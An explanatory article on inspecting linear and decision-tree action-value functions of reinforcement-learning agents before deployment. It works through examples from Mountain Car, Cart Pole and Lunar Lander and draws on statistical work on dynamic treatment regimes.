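# Inspecting linear and decision-tree action-value functions in reinforcement learning before deployment

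## Action values, and the two kinds of function a person can read

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a list of measured quantities, called features, such as position and speed. It then takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. Many agents predict how much reward will follow each available action and take the one with the highest predicted reward. They make these predictions with an action-value function, or Q-function.

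In most current agents, the action-value function is a neural network with thousands or millions of internal numbers that nobody can follow by eye. For small tasks, a much simpler function often works, such as a weighted sum of the features or a short tree of yes-or-no tests. An engineer can read all of such a function before the agent is deployed and look for predictions that make no sense, such as a driving agent's predictions that do not depend on speed.

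### Mountain Car and Cart Pole

Researchers have used two small control problems as test beds for decades, and both have few enough features for a person to read a linear or decision-tree action-value function. Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning tasks, includes the standard versions.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* is a car in a valley with a flag on the right-hand hill. The state has two features, position (from -1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (from -0.07 to 0.07). There are three actions: accelerate left, do nothing, accelerate right, with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Every step costs a reward of -1 until the car reaches position 0.5, so a good agent arrives early. The car moves by two equations:

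new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

The environment clips both results to their ranges, and a car that hits a wall stops. The task is hard because the engine changes the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, while gravity changes it by up to 0.0025. A car at rest at position -0.3 with full throttle to the right gains 0.001 from the engine, loses about 0.0016 to the slope, and rolls backwards. To reach the flag, the car has to back up the left-hand hill first to build up speed. Each episode starts with the car at rest at a random position between -0.6 and -0.4, near the bottom of the valley, and ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. An agent that never reaches the flag scores -200.

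In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. There are four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. It has no option of leaving the cart alone. Each step earns +1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart's centre passes 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. The highest possible score is therefore 500, and Gymnasium registers 475 as the threshold for good performance. (An older version stopped at 200 steps with a threshold of 195, which explains many of the scores in older papers.)

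In Cart Pole, the nominal ranges of position and angle are twice as wide as the limits that end an episode, so an action-value function gives predictions even for states that no running episode contains. Cart Pole also has an optional reward rule that gives 0 per step and -1 on failure. Action values under that rule lie between -1 and 0, while those under the default rule are positive and can run into the hundreds. A reader therefore needs to know which rule the agent trained on to judge whether a value is plausible.

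### From rewards to action values

An agent that looked only at the next reward would be lost in Mountain Car, because nearly every action costs the same -1. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards to come:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, and the return in Mountain Car is minus the number of steps to the flag. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much, and the return in Mountain Car cannot fall below -10.

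A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The action-value function gives each action in each state an action value, or Q-value, which is the return to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The greedy policy always picks the action with the highest action value. During training, an agent also takes some actions at random so that it learns the values of actions the greedy policy would not choose.

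The greedy policy depends only on the order of the action values within a state. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state would not change the agent's behavior.

Q-learning, a standard method for learning these numbers, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after each step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

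where s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, and a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.03 is climbing towards the flag. The car accelerates right. The engine adds 0.001 to the velocity and the slope subtracts 0.0021, so the new velocity is 0.0289 and the new position is 0.2189. Suppose also that the agent's estimate for this action was -8.0 and the best action value in the new state is -7.0. The target is then -1 + 0.9 × (-7.0) = -7.3, which is 0.7 above the old estimate. The agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to -7.93.

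Only the -1 in that sum is observed. The -7.0 is another prediction, so an error in one part of the function spreads to the values of the states that lead there. States that the agent seldom visited in training get few corrections, and their values may mostly reflect the initial guess or experience elsewhere.

Action values also do not always reveal where an action leads. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, the best achievable value depends on the distance to the exit. Two squares at the same distance therefore have the same value, and the value of a move does not show which of them it leads to, as Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They also prove that this ambiguity disappears for agents with a rich enough set of goals, and they recovered accurate laws of motion from the action values of agents with only a handful of reward functions,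 in Mountain Car and other tasks. There is no such general guarantee for an agent with one goal. A person who reads its action-value function learns how good each action is supposed to be, but has to get the physics from another source.

### A weighted sum and a tree

A linear action-value function gives each action a constant and one coefficient per feature:

Q(s, a) = bₐ + wₐ,₁x₁ + wₐ,₂x₂ + … + wₐ,ₙxₙ

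The x's are the features of the state, bₐ is the constant for action a, and the w's are that action's coefficients. The function has nine numbers for Mountain Car (three for each of three actions) and ten for Cart Pole (five for each of two actions).

Some authors use a single list of coefficients, with features that depend on both the state and the action. Poole and Mackworth's online textbook ArtInt prints such a function from one training run, with coefficients rounded to one decimal place. The constant is 2.0, and the coefficients of the first, seventh and tenth features are -1.0, +3.5 and 0.0. A reader who knows nothing else about the task can see that a one-unit change in the seventh feature has a large effect on the action value, while the same change in the tenth has almost none.

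The agent updates the coefficients with the same correction as before. It multiplies the error (0.7 in the example above) by the learning rate and by each coefficient's feature, then adds the result to that coefficient. For the car at position 0.19 and velocity 0.03, the constant for "accelerate right" rises by 0.07, the position coefficient by 0.0133 and the velocity coefficient by 0.0021. A linear function uses the same coefficients at every position and velocity, so the agent cannot correct its predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere. At position -1.0, on the opposite hill, the predicted value of accelerating right also rises, by about 0.057, though the agent has learned nothing new about that hill.

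Researchers also worried for a long time that the coefficients in linear Q-learning could grow without limit. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) built on a 2024 result by Meyn to prove that the coefficients approach a bounded set under a suitable exploration rule, and they derived how fast. The coefficients may keep moving within that set, so the ones a person reads can depend on when training stopped.

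A linear action-value function can also be long. A common design for Mountain Car covers the plane of position and velocity with several overlapping grids and gives every cell its own coefficient. The result is still a weighted sum, but it has hundreds of terms per action, so it is easier to understand from a plot than from its coefficients.

A decision tree divides the states into regions. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, describe the form exactly. Every branching point holds a split, a test of one feature against a threshold. A state goes left if the feature is below the threshold and right otherwise, until it arrives at a leaf, and the leaf holds one action value for each action. Here is an invented tree for Mountain Car with two splits and three leaves, on the same scale as the worked example:

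| States in the leaf | Accelerate left | Do nothing | Accelerate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity below 0 | -8.6 | -8.8 | -9.0 |
| Velocity 0 or more, position below 0.2 | -8.8 | -8.5 | -8.0 |
| Velocity 0 or more, position 0.2 or more | -8.1 | -7.5 | -7.0 |

Under the greedy policy in the table, the car accelerates left when it is moving left and accelerates right otherwise. In the worked example, the car moves from the middle row to the bottom row, and the update changes the -8.0 to -7.93 for every state in the middle row and no others. The agent treats all states within a leaf alike, and the predictions change abruptly at the thresholds.

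In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières found that decision trees were the most common readable form of policy. In most of these trees, a leaf holds only an action. Such a tree shows what the agent will do, but not whether the chosen action's value was much higher than the others or only slightly higher, because the tree doesn't include action values.

Smaller trees are easier to read, and a tree's size depends on when the learning algorithm adds a split. The older Pyeatt method splits a leaf to improve prediction, when the leaf's history of value changes looks like a mixture of two distributions. Roth and colleagues split a leaf only when they expect the agent to earn more reward as a result. On a simulated robot-navigation task, the Pyeatt method produced trees with an average of 194 nodes (splits and leaves together) and an average reward of -75.7 per episode. The newer method averaged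 20 nodes and -18.6 with settings that favoured reward. With settings that favoured small trees, it used 7 nodes (three splits and four leaves) and averaged -27.2, though one of the ten runs failed to find a good policy. Two states can share a leaf even if their true returns differ, as long as the same action suits both, so the values in a small tree are better evidence about the agent's choices than about its returns.

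A neural network for Cart Pole with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,610 adjustable numbers, compared with ten for the linear function. The network is hard to read not just because of its size but because each number's effect depends on numbers in other layers, so none has a meaning by itself the way a coefficient on pole angle or a threshold on velocity does.

### What test episodes measure, and what reading adds

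Before deployment, developers usually test an agent by switching off random exploration, running it for a number of episodes, and averaging the returns or counting the successes. They don't inspect the action-value function itself. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robot learning, is typical in using about 20 episodes per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot, all from the task's standard starting conditions. This is a sensible check because the average estimates what training is meant to maximise, can be computed for any kind of agent, and gives a single number for comparing agents.

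*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that average reward measures how well the agent has optimised its reward function, but not whether that function describes the job correctly. The paper recommends examining the policy itself, including where in the network the agent acts and how often it takes each action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "reward-only reporting" as a common evaluation failure, whose symptom is high reward alongside poor real-world measures. It lists the absence of stress tests as a separate failure.

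Better testing solves part of this problem. *CORE-RL* (2026) considers an organisation that has bought an agent and can only send it states and receive actions. The method measures task performance and safety violations under normal conditions, then again under increasing noise. That may be the best anyone can do without access to the agent's internals. But the results cover only the states that occurred in the tests, and random test episodes can miss a rare fault. The standard starting states are also narrow. Mountain Car always begins at rest within one ninth of the position range, and Cart Pole begins with the pole within three degrees of vertical and the cart almost exactly in the middle.

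Someone who has the function can work out the greedy action in any state, including states that no test has visited, and can see which features decided it. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue for readable policies because an agent that has learned the wrong goal can be hard to spot, and because after-the-fact explanations of a neural network may not match how it decides. When a person reads a linear function or a tree, they are reading the same function the agent uses to choose its actions, unless it is a surrogate model, which is a readable imitation of another agent.

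A Cart Pole agent whose coefficient on cart position is zero for both actions can still score a perfect 500 in every test episode, because it can keep the pole up for 500 steps while the cart drifts slowly along the track. A person who reads the coefficients sees the zeros within a minute and knows to ask how long the agent will have to run once deployed and how close to the end of the track it might start.

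## Reading the coefficients of a linear action-value function

To see what decides the choices of an agent with a linear action-value function, a reader subtracts one action's formula from another's. For two actions i and j:

Q(s, i) − Q(s, j) = (bᵢ − bⱼ) + (wᵢ,₁ − wⱼ,₁)x₁ + … + (wᵢ,ₙ − wⱼ,ₙ)xₙ

Action i has the higher estimated value in states where this difference is positive, and action j does where it is negative. The states where the difference is zero form a boundary, which is a straight line for two features and a plane for three. A feature with the same coefficient for every action cancels out, so it never changes which action the agent chooses.

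Here is a made-up function for Mountain Car, leaving out the "do nothing" action:

accelerate left: -50 + 10 × position − 200 × velocity

accelerate right: -50 + 10 × position + 200 × velocity

At position -0.5 and velocity 0.02, the values are -59 for left and -51 for right. At position 0.3 and the same velocity, they are -51 and -43. The value for right is higher by 8 in both places because the difference between the formulas is 400 × velocity. Position changes both values equally, so the agent ignores it and accelerates in whichever direction the car is already moving. Whether that does any harm depends on the task. At velocity 0 the two actions tie. Every Mountain Car episode starts at rest, so the first action depends on how the program breaks ties, which can't be learned from the coefficients.

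With more than two actions, each pair of actions has its own boundary. The states in which the agent takes a given action form a single convex region with flat sides. So if one action is best at all four corners of a rectangle of positions and velocities, it is best everywhere inside the rectangle.

Statisticians who study medical treatment choices separate the two parts explicitly. *Estimation and inference on high-dimensional individualized treatment rule in observational data* splits the values of two treatments into half their sum, which is the shared part, and half their difference. In the Mountain Car example, the shared part is -50 + 10 × position and the half-difference is 200 × velocity.

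Published coefficients are sometimes only differences from a reference. *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Cheng, Chen and Wang, 2026) groups drug doses for sepsis into blocks. Its model of the last treatment stage sets the block-specific coefficients of one reference block to zero, so each other block's coefficients are differences from that block. The zeros are a convention and don't mean that all patients would have the same outcome under the reference dose.

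### When the action is only an added term

Suppose a programmer lets all the actions share their feature coefficients and gives the action its own added term:

Q(s, a) = -60 + 10 × position + 50 × velocity + 0.5 × action number

Accelerating right has the highest action number, so in every state its predicted value is 0.5 higher than that of doing nothing and 1 higher than that of accelerating left. The agent therefore always accelerates right and never reaches the flag, because the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The predicted values still vary with position and velocity, so a list of them could look reasonable. For the choice to depend on the state, the function must include an interaction, a term that combines an action with a feature, such as a separate velocity coefficient for each action.

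*Dynamic treatment regimes* (Laber, Lizotte and colleagues, 2010) draws the same distinction in medicine. A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules, one for each stage of care, for choosing a patient's next treatment based on the patient's history. The paper's linear action-value function predicts the outcome using one list of coefficients that applies whichever of two treatments the patient gets, and another that applies only if the patient gets the second. Only features in the second list can affect which treatment the rule chooses.

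Their example is a trial of treatments for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The second-stage features include whether the child kept to the first treatment. That feature could predict school behaviour very well but be useless for choosing a treatment if it predicted equally well under both options.

### Coefficient size and feature range

In the made-up Mountain Car function, the velocity coefficient is 200 and the position coefficient is 10. But velocity has a range of only 0.14, compared with 1.8 for position. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's range gives 28 for velocity and 18 for position, so velocity can change a predicted value only about 1.5 times as much as position can. If the program measured velocity in hundredths, the velocity coefficient would be 2 instead of 200, and the agent would behave the same.

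Applying the same multiplication to the differences between actions gives 56 for velocity and 0 for position. These are the numbers to use for predicting what the agent will do.

Scaling coefficients by the range of each feature can reverse their order of importance. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted readable formulas to the behaviour of trained neural-network agents. For Cart Pole, each formula gives a single score that separates pushing left from pushing right. The formula for a DQN agent, whose neural network serves as its action-value function, has a coefficient of 1.48 on cart position and 3.97 on pole angle, so angle looks more important. But the cart can move through 4.8 units before an episode ends, while the angle can change by only 0.42 radians. Multiplying each coefficient by its range gives 7.1 for position and 1.7 for angle.

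A competent agent rarely uses the whole track, so those full ranges may exaggerate the importance of position. The ranges in recorded episodes better reflect normal operation, and they are the only ranges available for the two velocities in Cart Pole, because the task sets no velocity limits. To assess unusual starting states, the reader needs the wider range.

The constant also needs careful interpretation because it is the predicted value when every feature is zero, and that state may be unimportant. In Mountain Car, position 0 is partway up the right-hand hill, not at the bottom of the valley.

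### A real table for Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, another Gymnasium task, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. The state has eight features: horizontal position (positive to the right of the landing pad), height, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle (positive when the lander leans left), angular velocity, and, for each of the two legs, whether it is touching the ground (1) or not (0). The agent can do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine.

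Qian and colleagues recorded the states that trained agents visited and the actions they took. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each action a linear score and converts the scores into probabilities. These are scores for choosing an action, not predicted returns. A low score doesn't predict a crash, and a lead of 1 over another action means only that the action is about 2.7 times as probable. Subtraction works as before, because the action with the highest score wins. These are the coefficients for an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm:

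| Feature | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.137 | 0.318 | -3.41 | 2.95 |
| Horizontal position | 3.54 | 11.5 | -4.62 | -10.4 |
| Height | 6.66 | 5.51 | -11.5 | -0.643 |
| Horizontal velocity | -3.27 | 18.3 | 5.91 | -20.9 |
| Vertical velocity | 37.1 | 14.7 | -61.9 | 10.1 |
| Angle | -4.07 | -41.9 | 3.86 | 42.1 |
| Angular velocity | -3.52 | -32.9 | -7.75 | 44.2 |
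| Left leg touching | 6.20 | -0.354 | -1.32 | -4.53 |
| Right leg touching | 4.52 | -2.54 | -0.984 | -0.994 |

Each row adds up to roughly zero, so the table has no shared part and only the differences carry information.

The vertical-velocity coefficient is -61.9 for the main engine and 37.1 for doing nothing, a difference of -99.0. Vertical velocity is negative when the lander is falling, so a faster fall favours the main engine, as it should. The difference is -18.2 for height and -3.5 for the constant. For an upright lander directly above the pad with no sideways motion, the main engine has the higher value once the descent speed exceeds about 0.22 at a height of 1, or about 0.07 at a height of 0.2. The agent therefore allows a fast descent high up and brakes harder near the ground. Once both legs are down, the value of doing nothing rises by 13 relative to that of the main engine, so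 the engine shuts off after landing.

The side engines turn the lander. Firing the left engine tips it to the left, and the main engine then pushes it left. The agent should therefore favour the left engine when the lander is to the right of the pad. The next table gives the left-engine coefficient minus the right-engine coefficient for the PPO agent, the DQN agent and an agent trained with A2C, another standard algorithm. The last column gives the lean that cancels the effect of being 0.5 units to the right of the pad.

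| Agent | Horizontal position | Horizontal velocity | Angle | Lean that cancels 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21.9 | 39.2 | -84.0 | 7.5° towards the pad |
| A2C | -4.39 | 34.1 | -125.5 | 1.0° away from the pad |
| DQN | 3.80 | 4.27 | -10.1 | 10.8° towards the pad |

For the PPO agent, being 0.5 units to the right adds 0.5 × 21.9 = 10.95 to the left engine's lead, and a lean of 0.13 radians, or 7.5 degrees, removes the same amount. This ratio of lean to displacement is often easier to judge than either coefficient, because a person can picture a lander leaning 7.5 degrees. It also allows comparisons between agents, whereas the overall size of logistic-regression coefficients mostly depends on how cleanly straight boundaries separate the recorded actions. The DQN agent's angle coefficient is an eighth of the PPO agent's, yet the two agents lean by similar amounts.

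The A2C row looks suspicious, since a lander to the right of the pad leans slightly further right. But the row compares only one of the six possible pairs of actions. The position difference between the A2C agent's main engine and doing nothing is +15.3, so position affects this agent mainly by changing when it fires the main engine. The odd result may also come from a poor fit. When Qian and colleagues used the formulas to fly the lander, the PPO formula earned 99.1% of the original agent's return, but the A2C formula earned only 44.9%.

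They also tried a single linear formula that predicts the action's number, rounded to the nearest whole number. For the PPO agent, the vertical-velocity coefficient is -2.69, so a faster fall raises the predicted number. But the numbers are only labels. The left engine is 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine. The lander crashed when this formula controlled it, with a return of -258% of the PPO agent's.

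### Correlated features

If two features always rise and fall together in the training data, the data can't determine their separate coefficients. For example, if the two features are equal in every recorded state, the coefficient pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (100, -97) give identical predictions on all the data. The predictions can differ greatly in a state where the features are not equal. If the first feature is 1.1 and the second is 1.0, the three pairs contribute 3.3, 3.0 and 13.0 to the action value.

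When features are correlated, a small coefficient may mean only that a related feature's coefficient already captures the effect, and the contributions of two large coefficients with opposite signs may nearly cancel in ordinary states. An agent's own behaviour can create these correlations. For example, a lander that always leans towards the pad will seldom produce data in which angle and horizontal position vary independently.

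*Estimation in regret-regression using quadratic inference functions with ridge estimator* (Abdul Jalil, Mohamed and Mohamad Yunus, 2022) adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, because correlated features could make the equations for estimating treatment rules impossible to solve. With this penalty, the estimates were more efficient in simulations and on data about anticoagulant treatment. In the example above, a light penalty would give coefficients close to (1.5, 1.5). These are safer than (100, -97) in unfamiliar states, but the even split comes from the penalty, not from evidence that both features matter. Checking the correlations in the recorded states before interpreting a single coefficient shows which features are strongly correlated and should be treated as a group.

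### Averages over training runs

Training runs with different random seeds can produce different coefficients, and averaging the coefficients across runs can hide this. If a coefficient is +4 in five runs and -4 in five others, its average is zero, although all ten agents use the feature.

In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) trained agents on Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They fitted a linear function of 19 features alongside each agent and averaged its coefficients over ten runs. The largest average coefficient was for the feature indicating that the passenger was in the taxi. They took this as a sign that the agent had identified picking up the passenger as a subgoal. In a second version with pairs of features, they averaged only the nine runs that had learned the task. They did not report how much the coefficients varied between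 runs, so readers cannot tell from the averages whether all the agents relied on the same features.

Their function also predicts the value of a state rather than an action in a state. It has one list of coefficients for all actions, so a reader can't subtract one action's coefficients from another's. Kim and colleagues used it to add a bonus to the reward when the taxi moved to a more valuable state. The large coefficient means that having the passenger on board adds a lot to the predicted value, but a reader can't use it to predict the agent's next move without knowing where each action leads.

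A developer deploys one agent from one run, so that agent's coefficients are the ones to read. Other runs are useful for comparison. If the difference for position is positive in nine runs but negative in the run chosen for deployment, the developer has good reason to look further.

### Why a linear fit can miss the best linear policy

Many linear action-value functions come from fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that repeatedly runs a regression on recorded data. The regression minimises errors in the predicted values, but the function with the smallest errors doesn't always lead to the best actions.

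In a made-up task, one feature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the true advantage of acting over waiting in those four states is -1, -1, 1 and 9. The best policy waits in the first two states and acts in the last two. The least-squares line through the four points is 3.2 × feature − 6, which gives +0.4 at 2, so the agent acts there when it should wait. The line "feature − 2.5" has a much larger total squared error, almost all of it at 4, but gets every choice right. The least-squares line is steeper because that reduces the error at 4, where the choice was already obvious.

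Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2020) raise this objection more generally in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*. Fitted Q-iteration is designed to find the best policy of any kind, which may not be linear. Their method instead chooses from a fixed set of policies, such as rules of the form "start treatment when this weighted sum exceeds zero", and picks the one with the highest estimated outcome. It applies only to decisions about when to start or stop something.

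The best policy often isn't linear. In *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016) note that even very simple models of how patients respond can produce a highly nonlinear optimal rule. They first estimate the action values with a flexible method, then build a short list of if-then rules chosen to lose as little estimated value as possible. They call this loss the "price of interpretability". A developer could estimate the same loss for a linear agent by comparing its choices with those of a more flexible function on the same states.

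Regression also has advantages. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* finds that direct searches generally give more protection when the model has the wrong form, but warns that the gain from flexibility must be weighed against drawbacks. According to Laber and colleagues, one drawback is that estimates from direct searches usually vary more from sample to sample. They add that a regression model of outcomes can be checked against data in standard ways, which helps anyone inspecting the function.

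The coefficients describe the agent just as well despite this objection. In the made-up task, a reader can see from the formula that the agent will act at 2. But a strange boundary may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, in which case more training on the same features won't remove it.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The coefficients in the program are exact, so someone who only wants to know what the agent will do doesn't need confidence intervals. Intervals matter for claims about the task. If two actions' position coefficients differ by 0.3, a developer may want to know whether position affects which action is better or whether another batch of data would have given a difference of -0.3.

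For the last decision in a sequence, standard intervals work, because the regression predicts outcomes that somebody observed. Earlier decisions are harder. In the ADHD trial, children started with either a low dose of medication or low-intensity behavioural therapy. Those who did not respond went on to a second random assignment, either to more of the same treatment or to a combination of both. Laber and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps:

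1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the child's history and second treatment.
2. For each child, calculate the predicted outcome under the better of the two second treatments.
3. Fit another regression that predicts this number from the child's initial features and first treatment.

The error comes from taking the better of two estimates in the second step. Suppose the two second treatments are equally good for some child, and the estimated advantage of one over the other is +3 or -3 with equal probability. The calculation adds 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 1.5 when the correct value is 0. If the true advantage were 10, the estimates would be 13 and 7, and their average would be correct. The error therefore occurs only when neither second treatment is clearly better. If this is more common after one of the first treatments, that treatment looks better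 than it is.

*Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes (2011)* shows formally that if later treatments work exactly equally well for some patients, the estimated first-stage coefficients don't follow a normal distribution even in very large samples, so the usual confidence interval built from a standard error is invalid. *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* finds that bias can remain even without exact ties, because the value of the best later treatment includes the absolute size of the treatment effect.

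Laber and colleagues argue that near-ties cause much the same trouble as exact ties in samples of realistic size, and that treatment effects in most trials are small compared with the noise. The problem therefore remains when features are continuous, even though exact ties almost never happen then. They propose an interval that adapts to how close the later treatments are. They also warn against simply shrinking the estimates to remove the bias, because too much shrinkage can make them arbitrarily bad.

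*Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation (2023)* replaces the maximum with a smooth function that doesn't switch suddenly at a tie. Cheng and colleagues include the uncertainty from later stages in the intervals for earlier ones, and their theory allows the number of stages to grow with the amount of data.

Mountain Car has up to 200 decisions instead of two, and the Q-learning target takes a maximum at every one. A single wrong push often delays the car by only a few steps, so the actions' values are often nearly tied. If a developer fits a linear action-value function to Mountain Car data with ordinary regression software, the software computes the coefficients' standard errors as if the targets were observed outcomes, so the developer can't reliably use them to decide whether position matters in the task.

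## Reading the splits and leaves of a decision tree

The meaning of a split in a decision tree depends on how the learning algorithm chose it. Some algorithms split where the predicted return changes, and others split where the best action changes. A reader who doesn't know which kind of algorithm built the tree can easily mistake a feature that predicts the return for one that affects which action the agent chooses.

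### Splits that improve prediction

The usual way to grow a tree that predicts numbers is to put all the recorded data in one leaf and look for the split that makes the numbers on each side most alike. The standard measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

reduction = variance in the leaf − (share of data on the left × variance on the left) − (share on the right × variance on the right)

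Suppose an agent accelerated right at velocities of -0.03, -0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and the Q-learning targets for those four steps were -9, -9, -7 and -7. Their variance is 1. A split at velocity 0 leaves identical targets on each side, so the reduction is 1. A split at velocity 0.02 puts three of the targets on the left, where the variance is 0.89, and the reduction is only 0.33. The algorithm splits at 0 and then repeats the search inside each new leaf until further splits reduce the variance too little.

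Early tree methods in reinforcement learning also aimed to estimate action values accurately. Roth and colleagues recount that the U-tree algorithm of the 1990s started with a single region containing every state and kept dividing it to represent these values more accurately. In 2005, *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* combined trees with fitted Q-iteration, growing new trees on updated targets in each round of regression. The paper lists robustness to irrelevant features among the advantages of trees. This helps when reading such a tree, because a feature missing from it probably did little to predict the targets in the recorded data. But the paper also covers ensembles of trees with random splits, and a random split doesn't show which features matter.

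Even a well-chosen variance split may not affect behaviour. Here are two invented Mountain Car leaves, each with half its visits at velocities below 0. In each pair, the first number is the value of accelerating left and the second is that of accelerating right.

| What velocity changes | Values below 0 | Values at 0 or more | Fall in variance for each action | Gain in return from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
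| The value of both actions | -9, -9 | -7, -7 | 1 | 0 |
| Which action is better | -7, -9 | -9, -7 | 1 | 1 |

Before either split, each action has an average value of -8. An algorithm that chooses splits by variance reduction scores the two equally, but only the split in the bottom row lets the agent act better. A feature can therefore be at the top of a tree just because it predicts the return well under every action, like a feature in the shared part of a linear function.

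### Splits that improve the policy

Conservative Q-Improvement, the algorithm of Roth and colleagues, would make only the split in the bottom row. Each leaf keeps a list of candidate splits, with a few possible thresholds for every feature. For each candidate, the algorithm tracks the action values and visit frequencies that the two new leaves would have. After every step it estimates what each candidate is worth:

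gain = share of steps in the leaf × [left share × (best value on the left − current value) + right share × (best value on the right − current value)]

If the largest gain exceeds a threshold, the algorithm makes the split and resets the threshold to its starting value. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold by 0.01% and continues.

The procedure weights a split's improvement by how often the agent visits the leaf. If the agent spends 1% of its steps in a leaf, a split that would improve the return there by 1 counts as only 0.01. The tree may therefore group a rare situation with a common one even when the two need different actions. The thresholds are also coarse, because the settings with the highest reward used three candidates per feature. A split at 0.2 means that 0.2 was the best of three options, and the best action may change at 0.15 instead.

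A split can also turn out to have no effect on which action the agent chooses. The "current value" in the formula belongs to the action the agent has just taken. During training, that action is sometimes a random one with a low value, which makes every candidate split look better than it is. Values also keep changing after a split. A split with the same best action on both sides therefore doesn't necessarily have a hidden reason.

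In the robot-navigation test, Roth and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps and measured its reward over another 50,000. Their trees were much smaller than the Pyeatt method's and earned more reward. When they forced the Pyeatt method to produce small trees, its trees had 19 and 21 nodes and averaged about -102.6 per episode, compared with -18.6 for their own 20-node trees. In the nine successful runs with 7 nodes, their method averaged -18.8, so the extra splits in the 20-node trees added almost no reward.

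The size of those smallest trees probably reflects the training schedule more than the task. The required gain started at 10 million, and at 0.01% per step it takes about 160,000 steps to fall to 1. That leaves time for three splits in 500,000 steps, and each of these trees had exactly three. When Roth and colleagues raised the starting value above 100 million, the reward fell below -100 because training ended before the tree had enough splits. A developer who sees a very small tree should check how many splits the schedule allowed.

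This is one test on one task. Roth and colleagues mention preliminary experiments on other tasks but don't report them in detail. Learning a good tree directly is generally hard, and 17 of the 27 tree methods that Saulières lists instead fit a tree to an already trained agent.

### Following each path

Whatever algorithm grew the tree, a person can read it one leaf at a time:

1. Follow the path from the top of the tree to the leaf and write down each test and its outcome.
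2. Combine the tests on each feature into a single range. "Velocity below 0.03" and "velocity at least -0.01" become "velocity from -0.01 to 0.03". If two tests contradict each other, no state can reach the leaf and the reader can cross it out.
3. Compare the action values in the leaf. Note the best action and how far it leads the next one.
4. List the features that the path never tests.

Here is the result for an invented Cart Pole tree with four splits. Angles are in radians, positive when the pole leans right, and an episode ends when the pole leans about 0.21 in either direction. The discount factor is 0.99 and each step gives a reward of 1, so no true action value can exceed 100.

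| Region | Push left | Push right | Never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle below 0.02, angular velocity below 0.3 | 84 | 79 | Cart position, cart velocity |
| Angle below 0.02, angular velocity 0.3 or more | 76 | 81 | Cart position, cart velocity |
| Angle 0.02 or more, angular velocity below -0.4 | 80 | 75 | Cart position, cart velocity |
| Angle 0.02 or more, angular velocity -0.4 or more, cart position below 1.8 | 77 | 83 | Cart velocity |
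| Angle 0.02 or more, angular velocity -0.4 or more, cart position 1.8 or more | 22 | 31 | Cart velocity |

Cart velocity appears in every row of the last column, so it affects neither the predictions nor the actions. The tree does test cart position, and the predicted values drop sharply near the right-hand end of the track. But the agent pushes right on both sides of the split, so position affects only the predictions. To find which features affect the agent's behaviour, the reader has to check which features the tree tests and compare the best actions on the two sides of each split. Higher up in a tree, this means comparing whole branches, because a split on angle, for example, matters if any state would get a different action on the other side of it.

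The top row covers both an upright pole at rest in the middle of the track and a pole that leans 0.2 radians to the left, is still falling, and is about to end the episode. The leaf holds constants, so the agent predicts a value of 84 for pushing left in both situations. That value is badly wrong for the falling pole, although pushing left is still the right thing to try. The row also includes an upright pole on a cart at position 2.3, almost at the end of the track, where the agent pushes left only because it does so everywhere in the region.

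(Some trees hold a small linear function in each leaf, as in linear model U-trees, and then the predictions can vary within a region.)

The untested features are the most useful part of the table for finding faults, because each one implies a claim that an engineer can check against the physics, such as "When the pole is nearly upright and turning slowly, the cart's position makes no difference." Small trees are easier to check this way because they have fewer rows. A complete tree of 7 nodes has four, and one of 194 nodes has 97 or 98.

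### When the action is an input to the tree

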